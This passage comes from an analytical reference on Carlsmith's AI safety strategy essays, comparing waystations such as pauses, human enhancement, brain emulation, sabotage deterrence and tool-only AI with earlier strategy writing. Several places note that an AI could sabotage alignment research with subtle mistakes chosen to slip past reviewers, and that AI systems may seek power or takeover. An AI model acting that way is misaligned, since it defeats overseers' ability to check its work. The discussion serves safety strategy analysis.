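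Waystations are sometimes worth pursuing because small improvements across many developers add up. In the earlier example, ten developers each have an independent 95% chance of staying within their safety range, so all ten succeed about 60% of the time. Raising one developer's chance to 97% increases that figure by just over one percentage point, while raising all ten to 97% increases it to about 74%.

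But if one developer has only a 20% chance of staying safe and ignores everyone else, no improvement by the others can raise the overall chance of safety above 20%. Somebody has to stop that developer or change how it works. This is the strongest argument for thinking in terms of pivotal acts, but it shows only that the world may need one decisive result. A regulator, a chip supplier and a whistleblower could produce that result together, without anyone building a powerful AI.

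### The proposed waystations

Carlsmith lists the waystations below and names people who favour them or have written something similar. He leaves open how to proceed from most of them, so the last column gives the most natural continuation.

| Waystation | Advocate | Lever or labour it rests on | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global pause on frontier AI | MIRI; Miotti and co-authors | Capability restraint | Use the time for alignment research or human enhancement |
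| Enhanced human labour | MIRI's leaders | Enhanced human labour | Smarter researchers solve alignment |
| Automated alignment researcher | OpenAI's former "superalignment" team; Carlsmith | Future AI labour | Use it to align stronger systems |
| Formal verification of AI systems | The "Guaranteed safe AI" research agenda | Safety progress and risk evaluation | Build only systems that come with a proof |
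| Much better interpretability | MIRI in 2017; Anthropic, in part | Safety progress and risk evaluation | Check a system's motives before building a stronger one |
| Safety-minded global coalition | Amodei (2024) | Capability restraint | Set safety standards and enforce them |
| Mutual sabotage as deterrence | Hendrycks and co-authors (2025) | Capability restraint | Negotiate limits that each side can verify |
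| Ban on autonomous general agents | Aguirre (2025) | Capability restraint | Get the benefits from tool-like AI |
| Much better risk forecasting | Finnveden, in part | Risk evaluation | Decide when to stop and when to go on |

"In part" means that the writing Carlsmith cites discusses the milestone without presenting it as an overall strategy.

One waystation can lead to another. A narrow "scientist AI" might help researchers develop brain emulation, and AI labour might make a pause more feasible by helping with monitoring, negotiation and enforcement. Carlsmith warns that some versions of using AI labour this way "get very scary very fast". He also doubts that it would help much if governments could already impose a pause but lacked the will. He sees no need to choose a single waystation, since people can work towards many at once.

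### A test for waystations

Carlsmith says that a good waystation makes it clear why the path becomes much easier from there. This criterion alone rules out very little, because almost any milestone on the list would help if people could reach it and stay there. To make it a usable test, this reference divides it into four questions, a division that doesn't appear in Carlsmith's essay.

1. Can people reach the waystation from where they are?
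2. Can they stay there for as long as the next step takes?
3. What becomes easier there, and by how much?
4. What is the exit, meaning the way from there to victory or costly non-failure?

The answers combine in a simple way. If an effort makes a civilization more likely to reach a waystation and stay there, its value is

(added chance of reaching and holding it) × (chance of success from there − chance of success otherwise)

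Suppose the chance of success without a waystation is 40%. One effort adds 2 points to the chance of reaching a waystation from which success is 90% likely. Another adds 15 points to the chance of reaching one from which success is only 50% likely. The first effort raises the overall chance of success by 1 point and the second by 1.5. So a waystation that greatly improves the odds of success may not make up for an effort's small effect on the chance of reaching it.

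### Pausing to enhance human researchers

Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares advocate a plan with two waystations in sequence. *Resources for Chapter 13*, a page on the website for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, calls for a long global ban on advanced AI development. People would use that time to enhance human researchers, who would then solve the alignment problem.

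Their reason is that present human ability isn't enough. If Anyone Builds It's *Why would making humans smarter help?* argues that alignment is solvable in principle, but that humans are not yet at a level where thinking they have a solution is good evidence of having one. Alchemists, for example, sincerely believed they were close to turning lead into gold. Chemists could learn from such mistakes, but a mistake in aligning a superintelligence might kill everyone before anyone could learn from it.

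Yudkowsky and Soares therefore want researchers who can reach the right answer from little evidence. Their example is Einstein, who worked out general relativity long before satellite clocks could have forced physicists to accept it. They hope people one or two steps beyond Einstein or the mathematician John von Neumann would notice their own rationalisations and stop expecting clever ideas to work when they don't.

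This is a serious argument about the conceptual part of alignment, where experiments may not correct a mistake in time. It is weaker for failures that appear in today's models, since researchers can find many of those by trial and error. It also assumes that more intelligence brings better-calibrated judgement. According to the same page, scientists cling to pet theories until they die, and many of those scientists were very clever. Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that nobody has seen how people much cleverer than that would behave, which is true but doesn't show that such people would be better calibrated.

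The two authors say it is very uncertain whether enhancement would work, though biotechnology researchers have told them of promising approaches. They recommend also exploring several other paths that don't rely on AI. They reject the more popular idea of enhancing people to compete with AI. *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?*, from If Anyone Builds It, calls that project "doomed", because an AI could use the same improvements on a vastly larger scale.

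They think enhancement can't work during an AI race. Even people well above Einstein's level would need years or decades to solve the problem, so AI companies would have to stop first. Whether the plan is feasible therefore depends on whether a global pause is feasible and how long it would last.

Carlsmith expects biological enhancement to take more than a decade. Researchers would have to develop a method, use it to produce enhanced people, and then wait for those people to do the work. If the method worked only on embryos, the enhanced people would first have to grow up. AI might speed up the initial biology, but the enhanced researchers would still be few and limited to the speed of a biological brain.

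### What brain emulation would take

Emulation could in principle avoid the limits of biology, because people could copy an emulated researcher and run it faster than real time. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) defines an emulation as a model that reproduces a brain's internal causal processes at a chosen level of detail. A simulation only has to match the brain's outputs. For example, a language model trained on somebody's diary might imitate the writer well, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary doesn't mention, it would probably invent one. A true emulation would retrieve the memory or report that it had none. The main reason to trust an emulated researcher is that it has a human's motives, and a simulation could talk like a trustworthy person without having them.

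To build an emulation, scientists have to record a brain's activity, map its wiring, and fit a computer model to both. Mapping has advanced furthest. Researchers have complete wiring diagrams of adult fruit fly brains, and the cost per neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the first worm to about $100 in recent zebrafish projects. Recording lags behind. According to *The State of Brain Emulation Report 2025 launched*, no experiment has recorded more than 95% of any animal's neurons at once in enough detail to show each neuron's individual spikes.

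More money alone may not solve the hardest problems in brain emulation. Zanichelli and colleagues say nobody knows which biological details a faithful emulation needs, and the field has no standard way to tell a good emulation from a bad one. They estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation. Because the field is so small, Carlsmith thinks a massive increase in effort could make a major difference, though he still considers trustworthy human emulations quite far away.

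Schons, the report's project lead, thinks an accurate model of a brain with under a million neurons, such as a fruit fly's, could arrive in three to eight years (*Building Brains on a Computer*, 2026). If that succeeds, his optimistic estimate for the first convincing human emulation is the late 2040s, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars, but he says it could take another 20 to 50 years and cost ten times as much. He doubts that AI will shorten the whole process dramatically, because so many steps involve physical work on brain tissue.

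The closest existing attempt still falls far short. In 2024, researchers at Fudan University simulated 86 billion neurons on 14,000 graphics processors. Simulating five minutes of brain activity took about ten hours. They extrapolated the wiring from an MRI scan, which is far too coarse to show individual cells.

Schons expects the first human emulations to be generic, because scientists will have to combine data from many brains. This is a serious problem for Yudkowsky and Soares's plan. Carlsmith classes emulations as enhanced human labour only if they preserve human motives, and counts less faithful ones as future AI labour. A composite emulation might not qualify as enhanced human labour. Even if it did, nobody could vouch for its character by pointing to the life of one original person.

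Learning is another difficulty. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a forum essay with rough calculations done with help from an AI model, points out that most work in the field leaves out how connections between neurons change over time. Without those changes, an emulation couldn't form new memories and might behave plausibly only for seconds or minutes, which would make it useless for research. The essay suggests that if scientists got the rules for these changes slightly wrong, the emulation might resemble a person on long-term medication, recognisable but with a different personality and emotional responses.

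Early emulations would also be expensive to run. The essay estimates that running one in real time would take between 10,000 and 40,000 Nvidia H100 AI chips. At its central estimate of 20,000 chips each, the world's projected stock of AI chips at the end of 2026 could run about 2,000 emulations. If a chip costs $2 an hour to rent, an emulated researcher would cost $40,000 an hour, compared with about $4 for the AI agents that Chen and colleagues used for safety research. Future chips and better software would narrow the gap, but a pause that closed data centres would make emulations unaffordable or illegal.

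### Can the pause last long enough?

If a pause has a constant chance *h* of collapsing each year, the chance that it survives for *T* years is (1 − *h*)^*T*. The following illustrative durations allow ten years to develop biological enhancement, twenty for enhanced children to grow up, ten for biological researchers to solve alignment, and five for emulated researchers to solve it. They assume the first emulation arrives in 2048.

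| Use of the pause | Years needed | Chance it lasts if *h* is 1% | Chance it lasts if *h* is 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated alignment research | 5 | 95% | 77% |
| Biological enhancement of adults | 20 | 82% | 36% |
| Brain emulation | 27 | 76% | 25% |
| Biological enhancement of embryos | 40 | 67% | 13% |

Assuming a constant rate of collapse may be too pessimistic, since institutions that survive their early years can become harder to abandon. But better algorithms make a pause harder to sustain over time. If the computing power needed for a given level of AI kept halving every eight months, it would halve thirty times in twenty years, a reduction of about a billionfold. That pace is unrealistic for a world that has stopped most AI research, but even a tenth of it would cut the requirement eightfold. A twenty-year pause would therefore have to restrain research on algorithms as well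 as the use of chips.

Yudkowsky and Soares agree that a ban would eventually fail. *Can a monitoring regime last forever?*, from *If Anyone Builds It*, answers "No", because researchers would probably discover much more efficient methods in time, or someone would get round the ban. They see the pause as temporary, and smarter humans as one possible way out of it before it fails.

Advanced AI could shorten the wait for emulation. The forum essay estimates that emulation would arrive about a year after AI reached a general human level, or six months if nearly everything went right. Someone who distrusts automated alignment research might prefer this route because they think neuroscience is easier to check, since a brain model's predictions can be tested against the brain's activity. But the plan would then depend on safe and very capable AI labour, which it was supposed to avoid. Carlsmith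 still expects capable automated alignment researchers to arrive before emulation, because they require less slow biological experimentation. He adds that the two paths could start to merge if discoveries about the brain helped developers build AI that thinks more like humans.

### Would enhanced humans be safe?

The plan also depends on enhanced people being easier to trust than AI. Yudkowsky and Soares describe humans as "pre-aligned", with shared basic social motives, and expect modest enhancement not to change those motives.

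Carlsmith doubts that human motives provide this much safety. The usual argument that an AI would seek power, because power helps with almost any goal, applies to agents with human goals too. He thinks people feel safe around one another largely because no individual has a realistic way to take over the world. There is no reassuring record of people routinely turning down power they could seize. Humans may be reasonably kind, but they aren't especially willing to let others shut them down or rewrite their values, and some designs for safe AI require that willingness. Developers also put much more deliberate effort into shaping an AI's motives than anyone puts into shaping a person's, so the AI might turn out better in some respects.

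*If Anyone Builds It* accepts that fear of a power grab is reasonable. It proposes choosing visibly altruistic people, raising their intelligence slowly, and having them work in an institution with good incentives. These researchers would need only enough ability to design an aligned superintelligence, and wouldn't become superintelligent themselves.

How well this answers Carlsmith depends on the form of enhancement. A few hundred brilliant biologists and mathematicians in a research institute would still need to eat and sleep, and the police could arrest them. Thousands of fast emulations in data centres would have many of the options for taking over that make AI dangerous. Human motives therefore offer the least protection with emulation, the form of enhancement that promises to get the most work done. Biological enhancement is safer in this respect but needs a decades-long pause.

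Enhanced researchers might not provide a sure way out of the pause because, as Carlsmith points out, they may eventually have to study real AI systems, as ordinary researchers do. Someone would then have to let them build those systems during the pause and decide when each one was safe enough.

The plan makes most sense for someone who is confident that neither present-day humans nor AI can solve alignment, because then every quicker route fails and even a 13% chance of holding a pause for forty years is worth having. For anyone who gives automated alignment research a reasonable chance of success, the long wait is a poor main strategy. Enhancement research could still be a sensible backup, since it could begin without a pause and would be useful if a long one happened.

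### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and co-authors proposed in 2025 that countries could restrain dangerous AI projects by threatening to sabotage them, and doing so if necessary. Under this "mutually assured AI malfunction", each country would hold back because it expected its rivals to sabotage any attempt to race ahead.

The waystation may be easy to reach, because it could grow out of existing rivalries without a treaty or a new institution. Carlsmith considers this the proposal's serious advantage. But at first glance he finds the arrangement "dangerously unstable", since it works only while countries can't defend themselves well against sabotage.

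Suppose a successful AI project is worth 100 units to a country and costs 40 to attempt. If rivals can sabotage it 80% of the time, it returns 20 on average and isn't worth starting. If better security cuts their success rate to 50%, it returns 50, and the country goes ahead. The project breaks even at a sabotage rate of 60%, and no government can be sure whether its rivals think they are above or below that threshold. A country that fears its threats will soon stop deterring rivals also has a reason to attack early.

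If deterrence did hold, governments would gain time for safety research and a reason to negotiate. The main weakness of deterrence is that threats of sabotage could stop development but give governments no way to approve the next step. A government will want to sabotage a rival's *safe* superintelligence at least as much as an unsafe one, because the safe one would actually give the rival lasting power. Deterrence could therefore help bring about a verified agreement, but couldn't replace one.

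### Tool-only AI

Aguirre's proposal to build tool AI instead of autonomous general agents would be hard to carry out now. Frontier companies already sell AI agents and use them in their own research, so a ban would take away something people rely on. The ban would also be hard to maintain, because a developer can turn a capable general model into an agent by adding software that lets it carry out its own plans. Inspectors would therefore have to monitor how people use models as well as how companies train them.

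If the ban held, the gain would be large, because a system that doesn't pursue goals of its own has little reason to seek power. The ban would also give up some benefits, and Carlsmith thinks it would give up more than Aguirre hopes.

Whether the proposal needs an exit depends on how many of the benefits of advanced AI it gives up. If tools alone can provide most of the medicine and science that people want from superintelligence, a lasting ban on autonomous general agents is both an endgame and a victory. If they can't, the ban is a costly non-failure while it lasts, and people who want more will later need a way to build agents safely. Tool-like AI could help research how to do that.

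### How close the world was in late 2026

Nobody had clearly reached any of the nine waystations by late 2026. That year's pauses were short and involved one company at a time, and no coalition could set and enforce safety standards.

Enhanced human labour was the waystation furthest from being reached. According to *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, the most advanced simulation of a whole organism in 2026 was a model of a worm with about 300 neurons, and the model could reproduce basic movements but could not learn.

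Formal verification and interpretability had not changed how developers argued for safety. OpenAI relied on refusal rates and simulated traps when it decided that it could release Astra, and Anthropic's case for Claude Opus 4.6 relied partly on the model's similarity to earlier ones. A developer that could prove a system safe, or reliably read its motives, would have had little need for such indirect evidence. Forecasting had not advanced much further, because METR and Anthropic had trouble determining even whether Anthropic's models had already crossed a threshold.

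It is hard to tell whether governments were deterring one another by threatening sabotage, because they would have kept most of this secret. Any such deterrence had not stopped the leading companies from training stronger systems. The industry was also moving away from tool-only AI, towards agents that worked for longer with less supervision.

The automated alignment researcher was the closest of the nine waystations to being reached. AI agents could find fixes for known failures when people supplied a way to score the fixes, though they did badly at open-ended research. This is also the waystation that people could most easily believe they had reached when they hadn't. Inspectors can see whether a data centre is running, and a worm model that can't learn clearly falls short of a human researcher. But an AI that writes convincing safety research with a subtle mistake might pass every check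 its developer knows how to make.

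## What earlier strategy writing already contained

Most of the nine waystations had advocates before Carlsmith listed them, and a critic could say much the same about the rest of the framework. Anyone who followed AI strategy up to 2024 had already read that developers should make AI safer, test how dangerous it is and be ready to stop, and that AI could help with all of this. The critic could argue that Carlsmith's third essay added no facts or recommendations, only new names for old advice. The earlier writing supports much of this criticism.

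### The levers before 2025

Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) recommended "differential technological development", speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. Applied to AI, this means raising the safety range faster than the capability frontier. The idea covers safety progress and capability restraint in outline, but it doesn't include a way to find out where the safety range and the frontier are.

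Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, built a broader philosophy around a similar idea in *My techno-optimism* (2023). He called it "d/acc", for defensive, decentralised or differential acceleration. He thinks delaying technology does great harm but that AI deserves unique care. Nielsen, in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism* (2023), describes d/acc as combining ideas that people often think are in tension, and not simply a call to stop, slow down or go faster.

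Carlsmith acknowledges that his proposal is closely related to Buterin's d/acc. Buterin wants to steer technology in general against problems such as Covid and authoritarianism, while Carlsmith wants to direct AI labour at the alignment problem. Carlsmith thinks his narrower aim makes the safety feedback loop clearer.

Holden Karnofsky's *Racing through a minefield* (2022) came much closer to the three levers. Karnofsky co-founded Open Philanthropy, where Carlsmith also worked. He imagines rival developers racing through a minefield in which a single mine could endanger them all, and he proposes six tasks for cautious companies and governments.

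| Task | In the minefield | Closest lever |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment | Charting a safe path | Safety progress |
| Threat assessment | Alerting others to the mines | Risk evaluation |
| Avoiding races | Moving more cautiously | Capability restraint |
| Selective information sharing | Keeping incautious racers from catching up | Capability restraint, and safety progress where developers share safety methods |
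| Global monitoring | Stopping people who are about to step on a mine | Capability restraint |
| Defensive deployment | Staying ahead of incautious racers | Safety progress, through hardening |

Carlsmith's cave, with its heat lamp, flashlight and ability to wait, resembles Karnofsky's minefield. It is even closer to an earlier version of the minefield, in which Karnofsky described alignment as removing mines, much as the heat lamp removes slime. He changed this to charting a path after a reader suggested it. The minefield has the advantage of including several racers from the start, whereas Carlsmith introduces the cave with a single expedition and adds competition later.

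In *Catastrophic Risks From Unsafe AI*, a talk given in London in May 2023, Garfinkel divided protection against AI into safety knowledge, defences and constraints. Safety knowledge covers both tests that identify dangerous systems and methods that make systems safe, which Carlsmith separates. Defences include countermeasures, monitoring and reliable shutdowns, which Carlsmith would mostly count as safety progress. Constraints, such as licensing and emergency orders, are close to Carlsmith's capability restraint.

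Garfinkel's division handles some cases better than Carlsmith's. Interpretability, which was hard to place among the levers, fits under safety knowledge, and hardening the world fits more naturally under defences than under safety progress. But Garfinkel's categories don't separate a developer that has learned its model is dangerous from one that knows how to fix it, since both have gained safety knowledge.

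Garfinkel also described how risk might change over time, rising to a peak as AI becomes more capable, then falling as protection improves. People can "compress the curve" by lowering the peak or bringing the risk down sooner. If the yearly chance of catastrophe were 1%, 3%, 5%, 3% and 1% over five years, and negligible after that, the total risk would be 12.4%. Lowering the peak to 3% would reduce the total to 10.5%, while ending the dangerous period after the third year instead would reduce it to 8.8%. Carlsmith's two lines show whether a developer is within its safety range at a given moment, but not how much risk builds up while it is outside.

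The responsible scaling policies that companies began to adopt in 2023 combined safety progress, risk evaluation and capability restraint in one rule. Sam Bowman, who led a safety research group at Anthropic, described the company's version in *The Checklist* in 2024. Anthropic tested how much risk a model would pose without safeguards. If it couldn't show that its safeguards fully dealt with that risk, it would pause deployment, further scaling or both. This is nearly the same as keeping the capability frontier within the safety range, and it constrained Anthropic until the company weakened its commitment to pause in February 2026.

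Some of the earlier work is more precise than the framework. Bowman explains that tests need a buffer so that they trigger before the danger arrives. Suppose Alder, the invented developer, needs new safeguards by level 70, tests its models after every 5 points of progress, and has tests that can be wrong by 3 points. It must act once a model scores 62 (70 − 5 − 3). More accurate tests would let it act later, and Bowman hopes better forecasts will narrow such buffers.

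Bowman also proposes the "LeCun Test", named after the AI researcher Yann LeCun. In the test, a company adopts a safety policy but puts someone in charge who thinks the safety concerns are mostly nonsense. A well-written policy should still keep the company safe, or at least make any failure visible and hold the company accountable for it. Carlsmith deliberately leaves out who evaluates the risk and who acts on the result, but Bowman's test is mainly about whether a policy works when the person applying it doesn't believe in it.

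### AI labour and the sweet spot

In 2022, Karnofsky wrote that AI might help with nearly all of the tasks he described. It could do safety research, demonstrate dangers, and find and patch security holes. Rival projects could let each other's AI systems check for signs of risk, ideally with systems designed to reveal only relevant information, and governments could use AI to find dangerous projects worldwide. Carlsmith's fourth essay made the same proposal, to use AI labour for every lever, more than two years later.

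Karnofsky expected this help once AI could do a significant fraction of what humans can do today, which gives the sweet spot a lower limit. He didn't define an upper limit at which AI would become able to disempower humanity, but he suggested starting with limited systems that lack ambitious aims and using them to make later systems safer.

Bowman came closer to the whole idea. His plan has a middle stage called "Making the AI Systems Do Our Homework", in which AI greatly speeds up research while people can still loosely follow what it is doing. He thinks developers don't need to have solved alignment perfectly when this stage begins, because they would probably catch misbehaviour before it became a global catastrophe. He also wants safeguards that would prevent serious harm even if the systems tried to cause it. He expects that if developers have adequate safeguards for the superhuman systems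 of the next stage, it will be because of a surge in AI-assisted safety research during this one.

This is essentially the sweet spot, though Bowman doesn't use the term. He describes a stage that arrives gradually and might end abruptly, whereas Carlsmith asks whether people can widen it with countermeasures and stay there longer through restraint. They also differ in what they emphasize before that stage. Bowman calls staying close to the frontier "perhaps our top priority" because a company without frontier models can't do the safety work he has in mind, though he makes this subject to safety constraints that might be very demanding.

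Carlsmith credits other people for several of these ideas. He thinks he first heard the framing of the two feedback loops from the researcher Carl Shulman. He associates the strategy of reaching the sweet spot and staying there with Buck Shlegeris and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, though he isn't sure they would endorse his description. He also mentions a piece by Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt, still forthcoming in early 2025, with a perspective "quite similar" to his own.

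### Hard problems, poor responses and intermediate goals

Garfinkel's talk contains a partial forerunner of the distinction between the problem profile and the competence profile. In a "bumper" world, people avoid catastrophe whatever they do, and in a "waterfall" world they are doomed whatever they do. In a "tightrope" world, their actions decide the outcome. Garfinkel says the type of world depends on how strong the constraints protecting people need to be. If weak constraints are enough, people are in a bumper world, and if the constraints needed are sufficiently strong, they are in a waterfall world.

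In his write-up of the talk, also called *Catastrophic Risks from Unsafe AI*, Alexander Saeri adds that the protections can partly substitute for one another. Strict constraints may be less necessary if safety knowledge and defences are good, and more necessary if either falls behind. Carlsmith's levers can compensate for one another in the same way.

Garfinkel advises people who work on these risks to mostly assume they are in a tightrope world, even if that is unlikely, because it is the only one in which they can make a difference. This agrees with Carlsmith's rule of maximising expected value if people can't affect the outcome in the other two worlds, but it is less reliable if they can affect it slightly. In the first section's table, the easy profile had a 50% chance of being real and a 5% failure rate. Cutting that failure rate to 3% raises the overall chance of success by 1 percentage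 point. Raising the success rate on the medium profile from 60% to 63% adds only 0.9 points, because that profile has a 30% chance of being real. Carlsmith's sum includes the improvement on the easy profile, which someone who considered only tightrope worlds would miss.

Waystations also have a clear forerunner in intermediate goals, which *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance* (MichaelA and MaxRa, 2023) defined as more specific than "reduce existential AI accident risk" but less specific than a particular intervention. Michael Aird and Max Räuker ran the survey for the think tank Rethink Priorities, and Open Philanthropy commissioned it. They asked 229 people who knew the field about 53 possible goals for AI governance, and 107 replied.

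A global pause would count as both an intermediate goal and a waystation, but the definitions differ. A waystation has to make the rest of the path easier, whereas an intermediate goal only has to be specific to the right degree, so it could reduce risk a little every year without opening up any new way forward. The survey also asked for each respondent's "theory of victory", meaning a high-level plan for reaching *long-lasting* good outcomes from AI. This sense of "victory" is more demanding than Carlsmith's, since his victory doesn't have to last.

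### What was new

In this table, a dash means that the element isn't part of the idea as its author presents it.

| Earlier work | Three levers | Waystations | Problem and competence | AI labour for every lever | Sweet spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom on differential development, 2002 | Safety progress and restraint, in outline | – | – | – | – |
| Karnofsky on the minefield, 2022 | All, spread over six tasks | Steps from company commitments to treaties | Separates the technical problem from the strategic one | Yes | Lower limit only |
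| MichaelA and MaxRa, 2023 | – | Yes, as intermediate goals | – | – | – |
| Garfinkel on the tightrope, 2023 | All, divided differently | – | Compares the protection needed with what is plausible | For defences and constraints | – |
| Responsible scaling policies, 2023 | All, for one developer | – | – | – | – |
| Buterin on d/acc, 2023 | Mainly hardening | – | – | – | – |
| Bowman on Anthropic's tasks, 2024 | All, mainly for one developer | Stages set by AI capability | – | Mainly for safety research | Yes, without the name |

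The charge of relabelling is therefore largely right about the levers and about using AI to strengthen them, but it is weaker for the competence profile. None of these works adds up the chances of success across different versions of the technical problem, or treats the sweet spot as the point at which to use a limited capacity for restraint. Carlsmith's list of waystations is also unusually broad, since it includes treaties, mathematical proofs, brain emulation and sabotage as alternative routes.

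These additions are modest, and Carlsmith has doubts about saving restraint for the sweet spot. His main contribution is to describe ideas from company policies, governance research and technical safety plans in one set of terms.

Carlsmith's acknowledgements are uneven. He names Bostrom, Buterin and Bowman. He cites Karnofsky's 2022 writing for two narrower points, that a careless developer may go ahead when a cautious one holds back, and that safe AI systems competing in the economy leave less money and influence for rogue ones. His third and fourth essays don't mention Karnofsky's six tasks or Garfinkel's talk. These omissions may simply reflect how ideas spread in a small field where people talk to one another for years before anyone writes things down.

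### A map of the debate or of the problem?

John Wentworth's criticism of the fourth essay is more serious than a complaint about originality. He thinks the essay sorts the opinions in the debate well but doesn't follow the structure of the problem itself. He says that what people argue about mostly reflects social dynamics and is only loosely connected to how future AI systems will behave. Wentworth had found the essay annoying without quite knowing why, and was responding to a comment in which a reader called kave praised Carlsmith's "taxonomies of the space of worries and orientations" to the question.

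Carlsmith admitted that the essay and other parts of the series risked being "too anchored on the existing discourse", and asked where they lost contact with reality. Wentworth pointed to the section on objections, where Carlsmith had asked what the main objections to using AI for safety were instead of how the strategy might fail or what would limit its success. Carlsmith agreed that it is generally better to describe failures directly, but replied that this was a point about wording. He wanted to know whether the section left out something important or contained a substantive mistake.

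That is the right test, and Carlsmith's three core objections do fairly well on it. He separates honest failures of evaluation from sabotage, a difference that would exist even if nobody argued about it. If three reviewers each independently miss 30% of the honest mistakes in a piece of research, all three miss only 2.7% of them. But a saboteur who knows what reviewers tend to overlook can choose those mistakes, so adding reviewers helps much less. The two dangers need different remedies, which is a good reason to distinguish them.

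Kave's comment supports Wentworth's charge better than the section he criticised does. Carlsmith lists ways in which AI already helps with alignment, such as monitoring a model's reasoning for cheating and classifying dangerous requests. Kave noticed that all but one or two of them limit what an AI can do instead of shaping its goals. Carlsmith expects limits alone to be insufficient for superintelligence, so a list of what developers already do may be a poor guide to what they will eventually need.

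Karnofsky, Garfinkel and the companies all arrived at something like the three levers. But they belonged to the same small community and read one another's work, so their agreement is much weaker evidence that the levers reflect something real about the problem than independent agreement would be. Stronger evidence is that companies have had to apply the distinctions to actual models. A developer that wants to release a system has to find out how dangerous it is, make it safer and decide whether to wait, whatever it calls these tasks.

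Matthijs Maas wrote the literature review *Advanced AI governance* because he thought the field lacked clarity about its own research programmes. He separates research that clarifies the problem from research that identifies options and research that recommends priorities. Although these categories describe the debate and not the problem itself, readers can use them to see whether two people disagree about the danger, the available responses or which response to choose.

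Describing a debate can also show what it has neglected. In his introduction to the series, Carlsmith observes that people often discuss either complete control over what an AI wants or complete protection against an AI with arbitrarily bad motives. He thinks they neglect the large area in between, where control and protection are both partial and have to work together.

A survey of experts can show which goals they favour and help them coordinate by making this common knowledge. But treating a popular goal as a good one is dangerous, because a survey can't establish which goals would prevent a catastrophe, especially if all the experts have overlooked the same thing. To find that out, someone has to start from the outcome to be avoided, work backwards to what would prevent it, and try hard to find flaws in each step.

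### Who else has used it

The essays' reception is easiest to document on the forums where Carlsmith shared them. Moderators of LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk, curated the fourth essay, which means they recommended it to readers. The curator liked that Carlsmith laid out the questions from many angles and left readers to think for themselves, but found the number of concerns "dizzying" and had trouble deciding what to think about next.

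One reader suggested adding human-AI teams to the framework as another source of labour, because people can compensate for an AI's weaknesses, which might widen the sweet spot. Another wanted a separate axis for alignment, since two equally capable systems can differ greatly in how dangerous they are. The safety range partly covers this, but a single line can't represent a developer that runs two equally capable systems, one well aligned and the other badly aligned.

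These comments show that people read the framework closely, but it is not established whether other strategists have adopted it. The most prominent statements of 2026 used different terms. OpenAI described Astra by the capability threshold it had crossed, and Dario Amodei wrote about pacing the frontier. Both statements can be described in terms of Carlsmith's three levers, but so can Karnofsky's 2022 essay, just as easily, and it predates the framework. The fit is therefore not evidence that Carlsmith influenced them.

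## Whether the framework helps to set priorities

A framework can be useful even if its ideas are old and few people use its terms. Someone deciding where to put money or effort wants to rank the options, rule some out, or learn which fact would change the ranking. Carlsmith's levers help with this only if someone supplies numbers that he leaves out.

In his essay on restraint, Carlsmith argues that people should compare projects by how much good extra work on each can be expected to do, even if a project as a whole is likely to fail. He is answering people who won't work on restraint because they think it will probably fail. A treaty campaign with a 95% chance of failing may still do more good than a technical project that is almost sure to succeed, if the treaty would reduce the danger far more. Someone who rejects the campaign has to name something that would achieve more with the same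 effort.

### What an improvement in each lever is worth

A small formula, which is this reference's own and doesn't appear in Carlsmith's essays, makes the levers easier to compare:

P(failure at one step) = *u*(1 − *dr*)

Here *u* is the chance that a developer's next step would leave its safety range, *d* is the chance that somebody notices when a step is unsafe, and *r* is the chance that noticing makes the developer hold back. Safety progress lowers *u*, better risk evaluation raises *d*, and stronger capability restraint raises *r*.

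If *u* is 0.3, *d* is 0.5 and *r* is 0.4, the developer holds back from only one unsafe step in five (0.5 × 0.4), and the chance of failure is 24%.

| Improvement | New chance of failure | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Safety progress lowers *u* to 0.2 | 16% | 8 points |
| Risk evaluation raises *d* to 0.6 | 22.8% | 1.2 points |
| Capability restraint raises *r* to 0.5 | 22.5% | 1.5 points |

The formula multiplies risk evaluation by capability restraint, so the value of improving one depends on the other. If *r* were 0.9, the same improvement in detection would be worth 2.7 points instead of 1.2. If *r* were zero, it would be worth nothing, so a funder can rule out paying for better warnings at a developer that will ignore them. The formula also implies that if equal improvements cost the same, the weaker of the two is the better investment.

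The table doesn't show that safety progress should come first, because it leaves out how much effort each improvement takes. Lowering *u* by 0.1 might take ten years of research, while a new law might raise *r* by 0.1 in one. With the table's numbers, restraint is the better choice if the improvement in safety takes more than 5.3 times as much effort. Steps of 0.1 also aren't equally large, because 0.1 is a third of *u* but only a fifth of *d*. If each number improves by a tenth of its own value, safety progress gains 2.4 points and the other two levers gain 0.6 each.

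The ranking can also change with the difficulty of the problem. Suppose the next step is very likely unsafe and people are good at noticing this, so that *u* is 0.8, *d* is 0.9 and *r* is 0.5. The chance of failure is then 44%. An improvement of 0.1 would lower it by 5.5 percentage points for safety progress, 4 for risk evaluation and 7.2 for capability restraint. Pessimists about the problem profile therefore have a reason to favour restraint that optimists lack, even if both agree about how the levers work.

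Ranking all three levers requires knowing what resources each improvement would take, which Carlsmith doesn't estimate. In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) recommend choosing research problems by their importance, neglectedness and tractability. A problem is important if substantial progress on it would remove a lot of risk, neglected if few people work on it, and tractable if extra resources would bring much progress. The formula measures only importance, so a funder still needs to assess neglectedness and tractability.

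There is some evidence about how neglected restraint is. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, a 2026 forum post by the head of the think tank CeSIA, cites an estimate that AI governance work in the United States employs the equivalent of 202.5 full-time researchers and 55.75 advocates. He would prefer at least as many advocates as researchers, and perhaps three times as many.

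Tractability is harder to judge. In the same post, the author cites a study of ten-minute doorstep conversations, which he considers the gold standard of persuasion. The conversations shifted attitudes by only about 0.08 standard deviations. He concludes that one meeting with an official achieves almost nothing and that advocates have to keep coming back. That may be right, but it also means nobody knows what it would take to raise *r* by 0.1. He runs an organisation that does this kind of advocacy, and tells readers to discount his argument accordingly.

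### Two projects on three problem profiles

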